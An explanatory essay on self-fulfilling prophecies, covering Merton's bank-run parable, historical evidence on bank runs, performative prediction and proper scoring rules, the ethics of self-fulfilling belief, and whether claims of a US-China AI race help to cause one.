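# Self-fulfilling prophecies and the appeal to consequences: when the effects of a belief bear on its truth

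## The bank run: how a belief can make itself true

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief or announcement that leads people to act so that it comes true. The standard example is a bank run, in which depositors hear that their bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton named the idea in 1948, and economists, psychologists and political scientists have used it ever since. It seems to conflict with a familiar rule of logic, that the effects of believing something have no bearing on whether it is true. Logicians call a breach of that rule the appeal to consequences. In a bank run, however, the effects of the depositors' belief do bear on whether it is true.

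### The fallacy and the argument that resembles it

Someone who appeals to consequences concludes that a claim is true because believing it, or its being true, would be welcome, or that it is false because either would be unwelcome. Fallacy Files, an online guide to errors of reasoning, illustrates the first form with Santa Claus. Believing in him may make a child happy and well behaved, but that has nothing to do with whether he exists.

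The unwelcome form fails for the same reason. The belief that smoking causes lung cancer frightens and depresses smokers, but smoking still causes lung cancer. The belief also gets some people to quit, which protects them from cancer only because the belief is true. So we often have to know whether a belief is true before we can add up its good and bad effects, and in those cases we can't use the total to decide whether it is true.

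The guide attaches a proviso to both forms: the consequences have to be irrelevant to the truth of the claim. For Santa Claus they are. For some claims about what people will do they aren't, and then a different argument is available:

1. If people believe P, then P is more likely than it would otherwise be.
2. People do believe P.
3. So P is more likely than it would otherwise be.

This argument is valid whether or not P would be a good thing. Someone who has bet against the bank would be delighted to see it fail, but the chance of failure is the same for him as for a depositor who dreads it. In an appeal to consequences, by contrast, replacing "welcome" with "unwelcome" reverses the conclusion.

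The causal argument is weaker than it may look, though. "More likely than it would otherwise be" might mean a rise from 1% to 2%. The argument's second premise can also be false, since people may not believe an announcement. In his 1971 budget message, President Nixon counted on his optimistic economic forecast becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. Merton later objected that the prophecies of public figures fulfil themselves only when the prophet has wide credibility (quoted in Brandmayr 2023, *The Political Flexibility of the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*).

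### Merton's bank

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, told the bank run as a parable. It is 1932, and the Last National Bank is flourishing, with a large part of its assets in a form it can quickly turn into cash. One Wednesday its president arrives to find two dozen factory workers queuing at the tellers' windows, although their payday is usually Saturday. A rumour is going round that the bank is insolvent, meaning that it owes more than it owns. The queue grows longer and more anxious, and by the end of Thursday the bank has failed. Merton says that it had been solvent and would have lasted for many years without the rumour.

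Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false idea come true. He thought the pattern was found only in human affairs. Predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit, but the rumour about Millingville's bank changed what happened to the bank.

Merton's wording, in which a false idea comes true, conflates two claims. The claim that the bank was insolvent was false on Wednesday morning, and nothing that happened on Thursday could change that. The rumour made true a separate claim about the future, that the bank would fail.

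The difference between the two claims is easiest to see in a simple model from *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), a review of why American banks have failed. As an illustration, suppose a bank owes its depositors 90 and holds 20 in cash and 80 in loans that borrowers will repay in full. It is solvent, since its assets of 100 exceed the 90 it owes. But if depositors ask for more than 20 at once, the bank runs out of cash and a receiver takes over. The loans may be worth less under a receiver than under the banker. If they lose a fifth of their value, the receiver collects 64 against the 70 still owed, and the depositors who waited bear the loss. So a depositor who expects a run does best to join it, while one who expects calm has no reason to withdraw.

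Now vary the quality of the loans:

- If they pay back less than 87.5% of their face value, the bank is insolvent whatever the depositors do.
- If they pay back more than about 109%, interest included, even a receiver could repay everyone, and nobody has a reason to run.
- In between, the outcome depends on what depositors expect.

In general, for deposits D, cash C, loans L and a fractional loss ρ in receivership, the in-between range is from (D − C)/L to (D − C)/((1 − ρ)L). Within this range, the forecasts "there will be a run" and "there will be no run" are each correct if everyone believes them. A false rumour can make a solvent bank fail only within this range.

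Merton worried most about what people infer afterwards. The prophet, he wrote, will cite the course of events as proof of having been right from the start, and this "perpetuates a reign of error". The bank's closure on Friday shows that it failed, but it is poor evidence that the bank was insolvent on Wednesday, because a run could have closed a solvent bank too.

Most of the essay is about race, where the error did lasting harm. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were jobless and shut out of the unions took work from employers whose own staff were on strike, and the unionists cited this as evidence. Merton argued that the exclusion had led to the strikebreaking, since Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit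 Black workers.

He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. It is now usually called a self-defeating prophecy, meaning a belief or announcement that leads people to act in ways that stop it from coming true. For example, economists once found that shares in small firms earned higher returns than shares in large ones. Investors who believed the finding bought shares in small firms, and the difference disappeared from later data.

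### Biggs's stricter definition

That example comes from the sociologist Michael Biggs, though he used it to make a different point: the same purchases helped to make true the theory that share prices already reflect all relevant information. One episode can fulfil one claim and defeat another, so it matters which claim is under discussion. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tried to pin the concept down. He begins with a causal sequence:

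1. X believes that Y is p.
2. X therefore does b.
3. Because X does b, Y becomes p.

X might be a teacher, Y a pupil, p high ability, and b whatever the teacher does differently for a pupil she thinks is gifted. In a bank run, many depositors play the role of X. Each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to think the bank is in trouble, so the belief causes withdrawals that strengthen it.

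The rival explanation is always that the belief was right to begin with, as when a teacher notices that a pupil is gifted. To separate the two, Biggs asks whether the outcome would change if the belief changed and everything else stayed the same. He applies this test to one of Merton's own cases. Merton had held that white Americans underfunded Black schools because they believed Black children to be less intelligent, and that they then cited the poor results as evidence. Biggs asks whether correcting that belief alone would have made the schools equal. He suspects that the belief was more a rationalisation of hatred and fear, in which case it didn't cause the underfunding.

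The test also lets Biggs correct Merton's definition. Merton required the initial belief to be false, but sometimes there is no earlier fact that could make it false. Suppose police charge an unruly crowd that they take to be violent, and the crowd fights back. There may be no fact about whether the crowd was peaceable before the charge, but it would have gone home if the police had held off. Biggs therefore describes the initial belief as "false or arbitrary", where an arbitrary belief is one that could have been different and would then have created a different reality.

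His last requirement is that at least some of the people involved mistake the cause and think their belief merely reflected how things already were. This rules out conventions such as driving on the left in Britain, where drivers know they keep left because other drivers do.

But the requirement also seems to rule out some bank runs. In the model above, every depositor can see exactly what the loans are worth. They may still run on a solvent bank, each because the others are running, without anyone being mistaken about why it fails. Such a run passes the counterfactual test, and explaining the mechanism to the depositors wouldn't stop it. Merton's looser usage fits this case better because it treats the mistake as common but not required.

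Even a depositor who doubts the rumour may be right to act on it. Biggs points out that withdrawing money from a bank that turns out to be sound costs little, while a depositor who leaves it in an unsound one may lose everything. If the account holds 1,000 dollars and a wasted trip costs five, the trip is worth making once the chance of losing the whole deposit exceeds half a per cent.

### How often it happens

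Biggs reviews evidence on whether false beliefs can fulfil themselves and whether they often do. Experiments on teachers show that they can. Researchers pick pupils at random, tell the teacher that these pupils have unusual promise, and compare test scores later. In experiments that used IQ tests, and under the most favourable conditions, the chosen pupils ended up about 0.32 standard deviations ahead, a modest effect that put 63% of them above the comparison group's median. Outside experiments, there are fewer false expectations to be fulfilled, because teachers mostly form accurate ones from pupils' past performance. The effects also seem to shrink over later years.

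Biggs's evidence on banks comes from studies of three periods before federal deposit insurance. In the panic of 1893, banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened had looked no different beforehand from banks that escaped trouble, which suggests that runs did strike sound banks. In the 1920s some states insured deposits, which removes most of the reason to run. This roughly halved the number of suspensions that regulators attributed to runs, but those were a small proportion of all suspensions. Chung and Richardson (2006), in *Deposit Insurance during the 1920s*, add that suspensions due to mismanagement rose by about as much as those due to runs fell, so the total hardly changed. In the 1930s, the banks that failed had mostly been weaker beforehand than the survivors, even in the Chicago panic of 1932, which Biggs takes to be the setting of Merton's parable.

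Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) confirm this picture with far more data. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, they used language models to help sift 372 million newspaper articles and identified 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. The banks survived 2,074 of these runs. For nationally chartered banks, whose financial records still exist, they could also compare strong banks with weak ones. These banks had a little under a 1% chance of failing in an average year. The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher that chance was when a run occurred.

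| Kind of run | Rise in chance of failure |
|---|---|
| All runs | 38 |
| Runs on the weakest tenth of banks | 59 |
| Runs on the strongest tenth | about 10 |
| Runs that began with a false report | 11 |
| Runs that began with a false report, strongest third of banks | 0 |

Depositors often run because they have heard something bad and true, and the bank might have failed anyway, so the 38 points shouldn't be read as the effect of the belief. The 53 runs that began with a false report are much closer to Merton's case. Newspapers confused the First National Bank of Minneapolis with the First National Bank of Memphis and reported that the Minneapolis bank had suspended. In Los Angeles in 1910, a crowd gathered at a bank to watch a famous boxer deposit his money, and other people mistook the crowd for a run and started one.

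Eleven percentage points is still a big increase from a base of under 1%, so false beliefs did matter, but the extra failures were among weak banks. In 1924 a false rumour set off a run on a bank in Clovis, New Mexico, and the bank closed. Examiners then rated all of its assets doubtful, and depositors got back 29% of their money. For strong banks the estimated effect is nil. With so few cases, a small effect could have gone undetected, but flourishing banks like Millingville's almost always survived. The belief that there was a run on the bank made itself true within hours in Los Angeles, but the belief that a bank will fail has made itself true much less often.

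A run might finish off a bank that is weak but solvent, so showing that failed banks were weak doesn't establish how many failures runs caused. To estimate that, Correia, Luck and Verner looked in their review at how much receivers recovered. Before federal deposit insurance, the assets of a failed national bank covered on average only 75% of its debts. If receivership itself destroyed no value, about 8% of failures were runs on solvent banks; if it destroyed a fifth of the bank's value, about 22% were. Government examiners at the time put the share far lower, blaming runs or shortage of cash for fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 failures. The Great Depression is a partial exception, because the records for it are incomplete and more banks failed at its height than prior weakness can account for.

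Sound banks usually survived runs because their owners put in money, other banks lent to them, staff carried cash through the front door where the queue could see it, or they closed temporarily so that examiners could check their books and let them reopen. In the model, a bank that can borrow the full value of its loans has no in-between range.

A panic can still do a good deal of damage when the bank failure people feared doesn't happen. Banks that survived a run shrank their deposits and lending by about 7% of their assets, and the contraction lasted more than four years. *Two Centuries of Systemic Bank Runs* (Jamilov, König and colleagues, 2026), which covers 192 countries since 1800, finds that runs that drain deposits across a whole country are followed by output losses of around 9% over five years. The losses are larger when the run has an underlying cause, but they also follow runs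 without one.

### Four questions

At noon on Merton's Wednesday, someone standing in the lobby could ask four different things about the rumour.

1. **Is the claim true now?** "The bank is insolvent" is false. That depends on what the bank owns and owes at noon, and not on what the queue believes.
2. **Will it come true?** "The bank will fail" may well come true. Here the effects of the belief are evidence, along with the cash in the vault and the willingness of other banks to lend.
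3. **Should one believe it?** One should believe each claim as far as the evidence supports it, which could mean believing that the bank is solvent and also that it will probably fail. How much one dreads the failure doesn't come into it.
4. **Should one announce it?** Announcing is an act, and it is reasonable to judge an act by its good and bad effects; Fallacy Files makes the same allowance for policies. A newspaper editor who expects a story to lengthen the queue has a reason to hold it back, and would have that reason even if the story were accurate.

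## The published forecast: choosing among predictions that allow for their own effect

An editor can hold a story back, but a professional forecaster has to publish a number, knowing that it will change what happens. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this makes successful economic forecasting impossible. His reasoning, as *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises it, was that a forecast with enough authority and reach sets off economic activity that invalidates it. Similarly, if a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it up. Adjusting the forecast in advance doesn't obviously help, because people will react to the adjusted forecast instead.

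In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, studying prices, and Herbert Simon, studying election forecasts, showed that a forecaster can adjust a prediction for its own effect and still be correct. Let the response function R(p) be the actual chance of an event after someone publishes the forecast p. A forecast is self-consistent if R(p) = p, so that it is still correct after people have reacted to it. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point. If R is continuous on [0,1], there is at least one.

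To prove this, let g(p) = R(p) − p. R(0) and R(1) are probabilities, so g(0) = R(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) = R(1) − 1 ≤ 0. Since g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that g(p) = 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and at that p, R(p) = p.

This answers Morgenstern's claim of impossibility only in principle. The forecaster still has to find the right p, there may be more than one, and publishing it may do harm.

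### A regulator's forecast

Suppose a regulator can publish a probability p that a certain bank will fail this year. If she publishes nothing, the chance of failure is 0.3. If she publishes p, some depositors leave, and the chance becomes R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

She first publishes 0.3, which was the correct chance before she published it, and publishing it raises the chance to 0.45. She corrects her forecast to 0.45, and the chance becomes 0.525. She corrects it again to 0.525, and the chance becomes 0.5625. Each correction halves the remaining error, and the forecasts approach 0.6, the only solution of p = 0.3 + 0.5p.

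So 0.6 is the only forecast she can publish that will be right. Publishing it also makes the bank twice as likely to fail as it would be if she stayed silent. She can use self-consistency to choose which number to publish, but not to decide whether to publish one at all.

Now suppose her pay depends on her accuracy, measured by squared error. She loses (1 − p)² if the bank fails and p² if it survives, so her expected loss is

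R(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − R(p))p² = 0.30 − 0.10p.

| Forecast published | Actual chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

She minimizes her expected loss by announcing that the bank is certain to fail. The bank then fails with probability 0.8, so her forecast is 20 percentage points too high, but her announcement has made the outcome easier to predict.

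This is surprising because squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters do best by reporting what they really believe. But that guarantee depends on an assumption. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of it to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who assumed that the forecaster could not influence the event. For a general response function, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

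p − R(p) = R′(p)(p − ½).

The left side is the forecaster's error. It is zero only if a small change in her forecast would not change the chance of the event, or if her forecast is one half. Where a higher forecast raises the chance, she exaggerates, giving a number that is too high if it is above one half and too low if it is below.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. For every strictly proper rule, some response functions have a single self-consistent forecast that is not the best-scoring one. The size of the error depends on the forecaster's influence. If the regulator's influence were half as strong and 0.6 were still self-consistent, so that R(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p, she would publish 0.65 and the actual chance would be 0.6125.

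For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. These rules are impractical because the forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake for forecasts near two thirds but only a few cents for forecasts near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

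### Learning and steering

The regulator's problem is a simple case of the one that *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced to machine learning. In the paper's main example, a lender's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the lender charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper describes such effects with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. For the regulator, θ is p, and D(p) is the distribution in which failure has probability R(p).

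A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that the first one produces. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected loss when each model is judged on the data it produces itself. The regulator's stable forecast is 0.6 and her optimal one is 1.

The advantage of publishing 1 comes from its effect on the chance of failure. Suppose she now publishes 0.6. If the chance of failure stayed at 0.6, switching to 1 would raise her expected loss from 0.24 to 0.40. But the switch also raises the chance to 0.8, which lowers the loss to 0.20. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call fitting a forecast to current conditions *learning*, and moving conditions to where the forecast does better *steering*. Here the switch raises her loss by 0.16 through learning and lowers it by 0.20 through steering.

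Companies usually deal with shifting data by retraining their models on the latest batch, which is what the regulator did when she kept correcting her forecast. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this converges on a stable model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where

- ε is how far the data can move per unit of change in the model,
- γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves as the model changes, and
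- β is a limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes with the model or the data.

For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, meaning that raising the forecast by one point must move the outcome by less than one point. The regulator's ε is 0.5, which is why her error halved each time. Beyond the threshold, retraining can fail because the model can jump back and forth forever.

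The framework also assumes that the same forecast always produces the same response, however many forecasts came before it. That is reasonable for a lender with thousands of applicants. But a particular bank fails only once, so the regulator would have to correct her forecasts across many similar banks, or know R and use it to calculate the forecast before publishing.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. The regulator can check that 0.6 is stable by seeing whether about 60% of the banks with that forecast fail, but to discover that 1 would score better, she has to know what would happen if she published 1.

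But comparing forecasts with outcomes can badly mislead people. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. One predicts which patients will die, and doctors may respond to a bad prognosis by withdrawing life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. The other predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, and staff respond with follow-up care that keeps them out of hospital. By this check, the mortality model would look good and the readmission model bad, even if the readmission model were the one helping patients. Merton's worry about prophets who cite the course of events as proof that they were right applies here too, and the remedy is again to ask the counterfactual question of what would have happened to these patients under a different forecast.

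### When the response jumps

The 1954 proof requires R to be continuous, but in practice it often isn't, because people act on thresholds. Suppose the finance ministry rescues any bank whose published chance of failure is above 0.5, and a rescue cuts the chance to 0.1. For forecasts up to 0.5, the regulator's old formula holds, and the actual chance is higher than the forecast. For forecasts above 0.5, the actual chance is 0.1, which is lower than the forecast. Because R jumps from above p to below it at 0.5, R(p) never equals p, and the regulator has no self-consistent forecast. If she keeps correcting her forecast, she cycles forever through 0.1, 0.35, 0.475 and 0.5375.

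She can get around this by randomising. Suppose she forecasts for many such banks, publishing 0.500 for a random eight out of nine and 0.501 for the rest. Banks in the larger group fail 55% of the time and those in the smaller group 10% of the time, an average of 50%. Her forecasts are therefore calibrated when rounded to the nearest per cent, meaning that events she gives a 50% chance happen half the time, even though both groups of forecasts are wrong when read to three decimal places.

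In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) showed that forecasters can always do something like this, efficiently and without knowing R. He starts from existing algorithms that stay calibrated even against an opponent who picks each outcome after seeing the forecast. Such an opponent could imitate any response function, so the guarantee also holds when outcomes follow R. The forecaster runs one of these algorithms for n rounds, keeps the forecasting rule from each round, and picks one of the rules at random for every new case. With the best of these algorithms, the calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

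Perdomo also showed that the resulting forecasts may be of little use. In his example, R(p) is p + 0.01 for forecasts up to one half and p − 0.01 above it. Randomising between one half and a number just above it is calibrated, but its expected squared error is about 0.25, essentially the worst possible here. Publishing 0 or 1 would give an error of only 0.01. He concludes that calibration isn't enough, and that a good forecaster in such a setting has to steer the outcome.

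If the event is a bank failure, publishing a forecast of 0% leaves the bank with a 1% chance of failing, and publishing 100% leaves it with a 99% chance. The two forecasts are equally accurate, so accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the one that will probably save the bank.

### Choosing by what one wants

The same thing happens when several forecasts are self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper forecasting a bank run, with R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated correction leads to 0.1 from any starting point below 0.6, and to 0.9 from any above it. The expected squared error of a self-consistent forecast is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9.

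It seems clear that the newspaper should publish 0.1, since the forecast will be correct and a run is bad for nearly everyone. The main worry is that readers may lose trust, because they can't easily tell an editor who picks the best of several correct forecasts from one who publishes whatever is reassuring. If they stop believing the forecasts, R changes. Fybish and Susnjak report that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi similarly worries that welcoming the effects of forecasts may let values shape models in ways that undermine their credibility. He is just as wary of cancelling those effects out, since that may give up real benefits.

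It is harder to say whether someone may choose a *belief* in this way. The American philosopher William James thought that they may. In *The Sentiment of Rationality* he imagined being stuck on a mountain in the Alps, where the only way out is a dangerous leap that he has no evidence he can make. Confidence would steady him and get him across, while doubt would make him hesitate, jump in despair and fall. James concluded that it is wise in such cases to believe what one wants to be true, because the belief helps to make it true.

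Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, formalised this kind of case in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). In her example Leap, Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence (his degree of belief) that he will succeed. So R(x) = x, and every credence is self-consistent. Squared error favours credences of 0 and 1, but it ranks certainty of death and certainty of success equally.

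In her example Promotion, confidence has the opposite effect. The more confident Alice is that she will be promoted, the less likely her insecure boss is to promote her, so R(x) = 1 − x. Only a credence of one half is self-consistent, so Alice can't use her wishes to choose among self-consistent credences. Being sure that she won't get the promotion would be best for her career, since she would then certainly get it, but her belief would be completely wrong.

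Bob's position requires belief to have a lot of influence on the outcome. Two different credences can both be self-consistent only if, between them, the chance rises on average by a full point for every point of belief. If confidence helped Bob only as much as the regulator's forecasts hurt the bank, his one self-consistent credence would be 0.6. Being certain would raise his chance to 0.8, so he would have a good practical reason to be certain, but he would also be overconfident. Following James's advice would then mean believing something that his evidence doesn't support.

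Bank runs usually seem to fall short of this too. A bank's usual risk of failure was under 1%, and a run started by a false report added 11 points. If that is roughly the most that belief could add to a typical bank's risk, no forecast of failure above about 12% could have been self-consistent. Some weak banks may well have been exceptions.

Antill (2018), in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, would reject James's advice even in Leap. He argues against the view, defended most fully by David Velleman, that we are free to believe whatever we like when our belief will come out true either way. Antill distinguishes between acquiring a true belief and believing what is true. Normally one can't show that a belief would be true without showing that the thing believed is true, but with self-fulfilling beliefs one can. Bob can show that he would be right if he were certain of success, and also if he were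 certain of failure, but neither shows whether he will succeed. Even though the belief will be true by the time he holds it, he still hasn't established which outcome will happen. Antill argues that if the point of believing is to get that question right, then practical reasons for believing are out of place, and in fact nobody can form a belief on the basis of them.

Marxen, in *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, reaches a similar conclusion from the connection between belief and action. Suppose your toothbrush is good for another month, but if you became convinced that you would never use it again, you would throw it out, which would make the belief true. Marxen argues that if it is rational to believe something, it is rational to act as if it is probably true. It isn't rational to buy a new toothbrush today, so the belief isn't rational either. This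 is convincing for the toothbrush, where you have good evidence about what you will do, but it has less force against James's climber, who has no such evidence.

The best reply to Antill is that Bob can't get the evidence that Antill's standard requires him to wait for. Only Bob's credence determines his chance of success, so he has no evidence about whether he will succeed until he has settled on one. Suspending judgement also affects the outcome, since a credence of one half gives him an even chance of falling. Whatever credence he settles on, he will then have excellent evidence for it, because he knows both his credence and R. So even if his wish to live leads him to a high credence, he never holds a belief that his evidence contradicts. Antill leaves open that there may be some way to settle such ties other than believing at will for practical reasons.

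One such way is for Bob to do things that make him confident, such as remembering jumps he has made before or letting a friend encourage him. He does them because he wants to live, which is a good reason to act. Once they work, his confidence is evidence that he will get across. Reasoning "I am confident now, and when I'm confident I make it" relies on a cause, whereas "falling would be terrible, so I won't fall" would be an appeal to consequences.

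## The claim that an AI race is inevitable

Bob's confidence affects only his own jump, but when two countries distrust each other, a belief can also come true through the other side's reaction. Merton described such a case in the same essay as his bank example. People believe that war between two nations is "inevitable", so their representatives grow further apart, and each answers the other's "offensive" move with a "defensive" one (the quotation marks are Merton's). The same move looks defensive to the government that makes it and offensive to its neighbour. Arms, raw materials and soldiers pile up, and eventually the expectation of war helps to cause it.

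Since about 2017, many people in Washington and Silicon Valley have said that the United States and China are racing to build AGI or superintelligence, and that neither can safely stop. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence would be far more capable still. Critics reply that claiming there is a race helps to cause it.

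### How a race can start from a mistake

The critics have in mind a loop between two rivals, A and B:

1. A believes that B is racing.
2. A therefore speeds up, or restricts B's access to something B needs.
3. B responds by speeding up too.
4. A takes B's response as confirmation that B was racing all along.

Unlike a bank run, an AI race depends on what the other side does. If B ignores A or can't afford to keep up, A's belief that a race is inevitable stays false.

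A can enter the loop even while thinking that B probably isn't racing. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine", on which whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. People who accept this think it much worse to hold back by mistake than to race by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's losses are:

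| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | 90 |
| A races | 10 | 30 |

If A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is racing, A's expected loss is 18 if it holds back and 14 if it races. So racing looks prudent, as it would at any chance above one in seven.

But this calculation assumes that A's choice doesn't affect whether B races. Suppose A's racing raises the chance that B races to 90%. Racing then has an expected loss of 28, and A should hold back. A should race only if the chance of B racing unprovoked is above 31%. If that chance is between 14% and 31%, a government that ignores its effect on its rival will race even though holding back has a lower expected loss.

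### From China's 2017 plan to the AI Action Plan

In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing a race date from then, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. So the American belief began partly as a reaction to a real Chinese policy.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a US panel chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned that America wasn't prepared for Chinese competition. It asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

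In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this as a sign that the race narrative had taken hold in America. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said it showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order. This resembles step 4, but the loop is complete only if DeepSeek built R1 in response to American policy.

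The Biden and Trump administrations meant different things by the AI race. Biden's officials wanted to keep China from reaching AGI first, so they withheld chips. Several of Trump's officials doubt that AGI is close, and Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology, in which case selling chips to China can count as winning. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, with the tagline "Winning the Race", and Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) points out that the administration had also decided to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. Anyone who calls the race inevitable has to say which race they mean.

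### Who promoted the claim, and what Beijing has published

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim investigated who promoted the claim in their 2026 paper *When the Chips Are Down*, and the Transformer article is a co-author's account of that research. It found American technology companies using the claim for many purposes:

- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting uses of AI such as facial recognition would leave America behind China.
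- Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large defence contracts.
- Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

These companies gain from the claim, which is a good reason to check it, but it could be true all the same.

The researchers checked this claim against Chinese policy. The Chinese government doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, which concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. In the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, it promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". It also hasn't centralised the country's computing power, a step the researchers consider necessary for a serious state effort to build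 AGI. Published plans can't rule out a secret programme, but one on the scale of a serious state effort would probably need computing power that outsiders could notice.

Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They warn that it may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, and that Washington could goad it into doing so. In their view, either side might lose such a race, it might lead to nuclear war, or humans might lose control of AI. Their warning about China's reaction is a prediction that step 3 will happen. They give reasons for expecting this but don't measure how strongly China would respond.

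Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there pointed to its first line, about a race for "global dominance", and said that it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it suggests that American talk of a race might speed China up by weakening the Chinese advocates of caution, even if such talk persuades nobody in Beijing that AGI is near.

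### Reasons to race that don't depend on the story

Even some critics of the arms-race framing think nations would compete over AI without it. Verity Harding directs the Cambridge project behind the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays against that framing. She argues that competition between nations over AI is inevitable, and that calling it an arms race makes it more nationalistic and leaves less room for collaboration.

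The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer notes that Zhipu has raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Alibaba is much richer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", though his impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously and superintelligence much less so.

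American companies would also still be racing one another if everyone in Washington stopped talking about China. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, so investors gave them another reason to keep going.

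### Attempts to slow down in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him. This was surprising in an industry that, Martin says, has a "collective fatalism", the belief that if a technology is possible, someone will sooner or later invent it. That belief counts against an indefinite pause, but what companies do now could still affect when a technology is invented.

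*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay also urged Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. China's Foreign Ministry accused him of fearmongering. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans for and against slowing down both wanted to contain China. The Speaker of the US House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would cost America its competitive edge over China. Chinese commentators therefore took a proposal to slow down as a move in the race, much as Merton's two nations misread each other, although the request for chip restrictions gave them some grounds for doing so.

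Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six months to a year.

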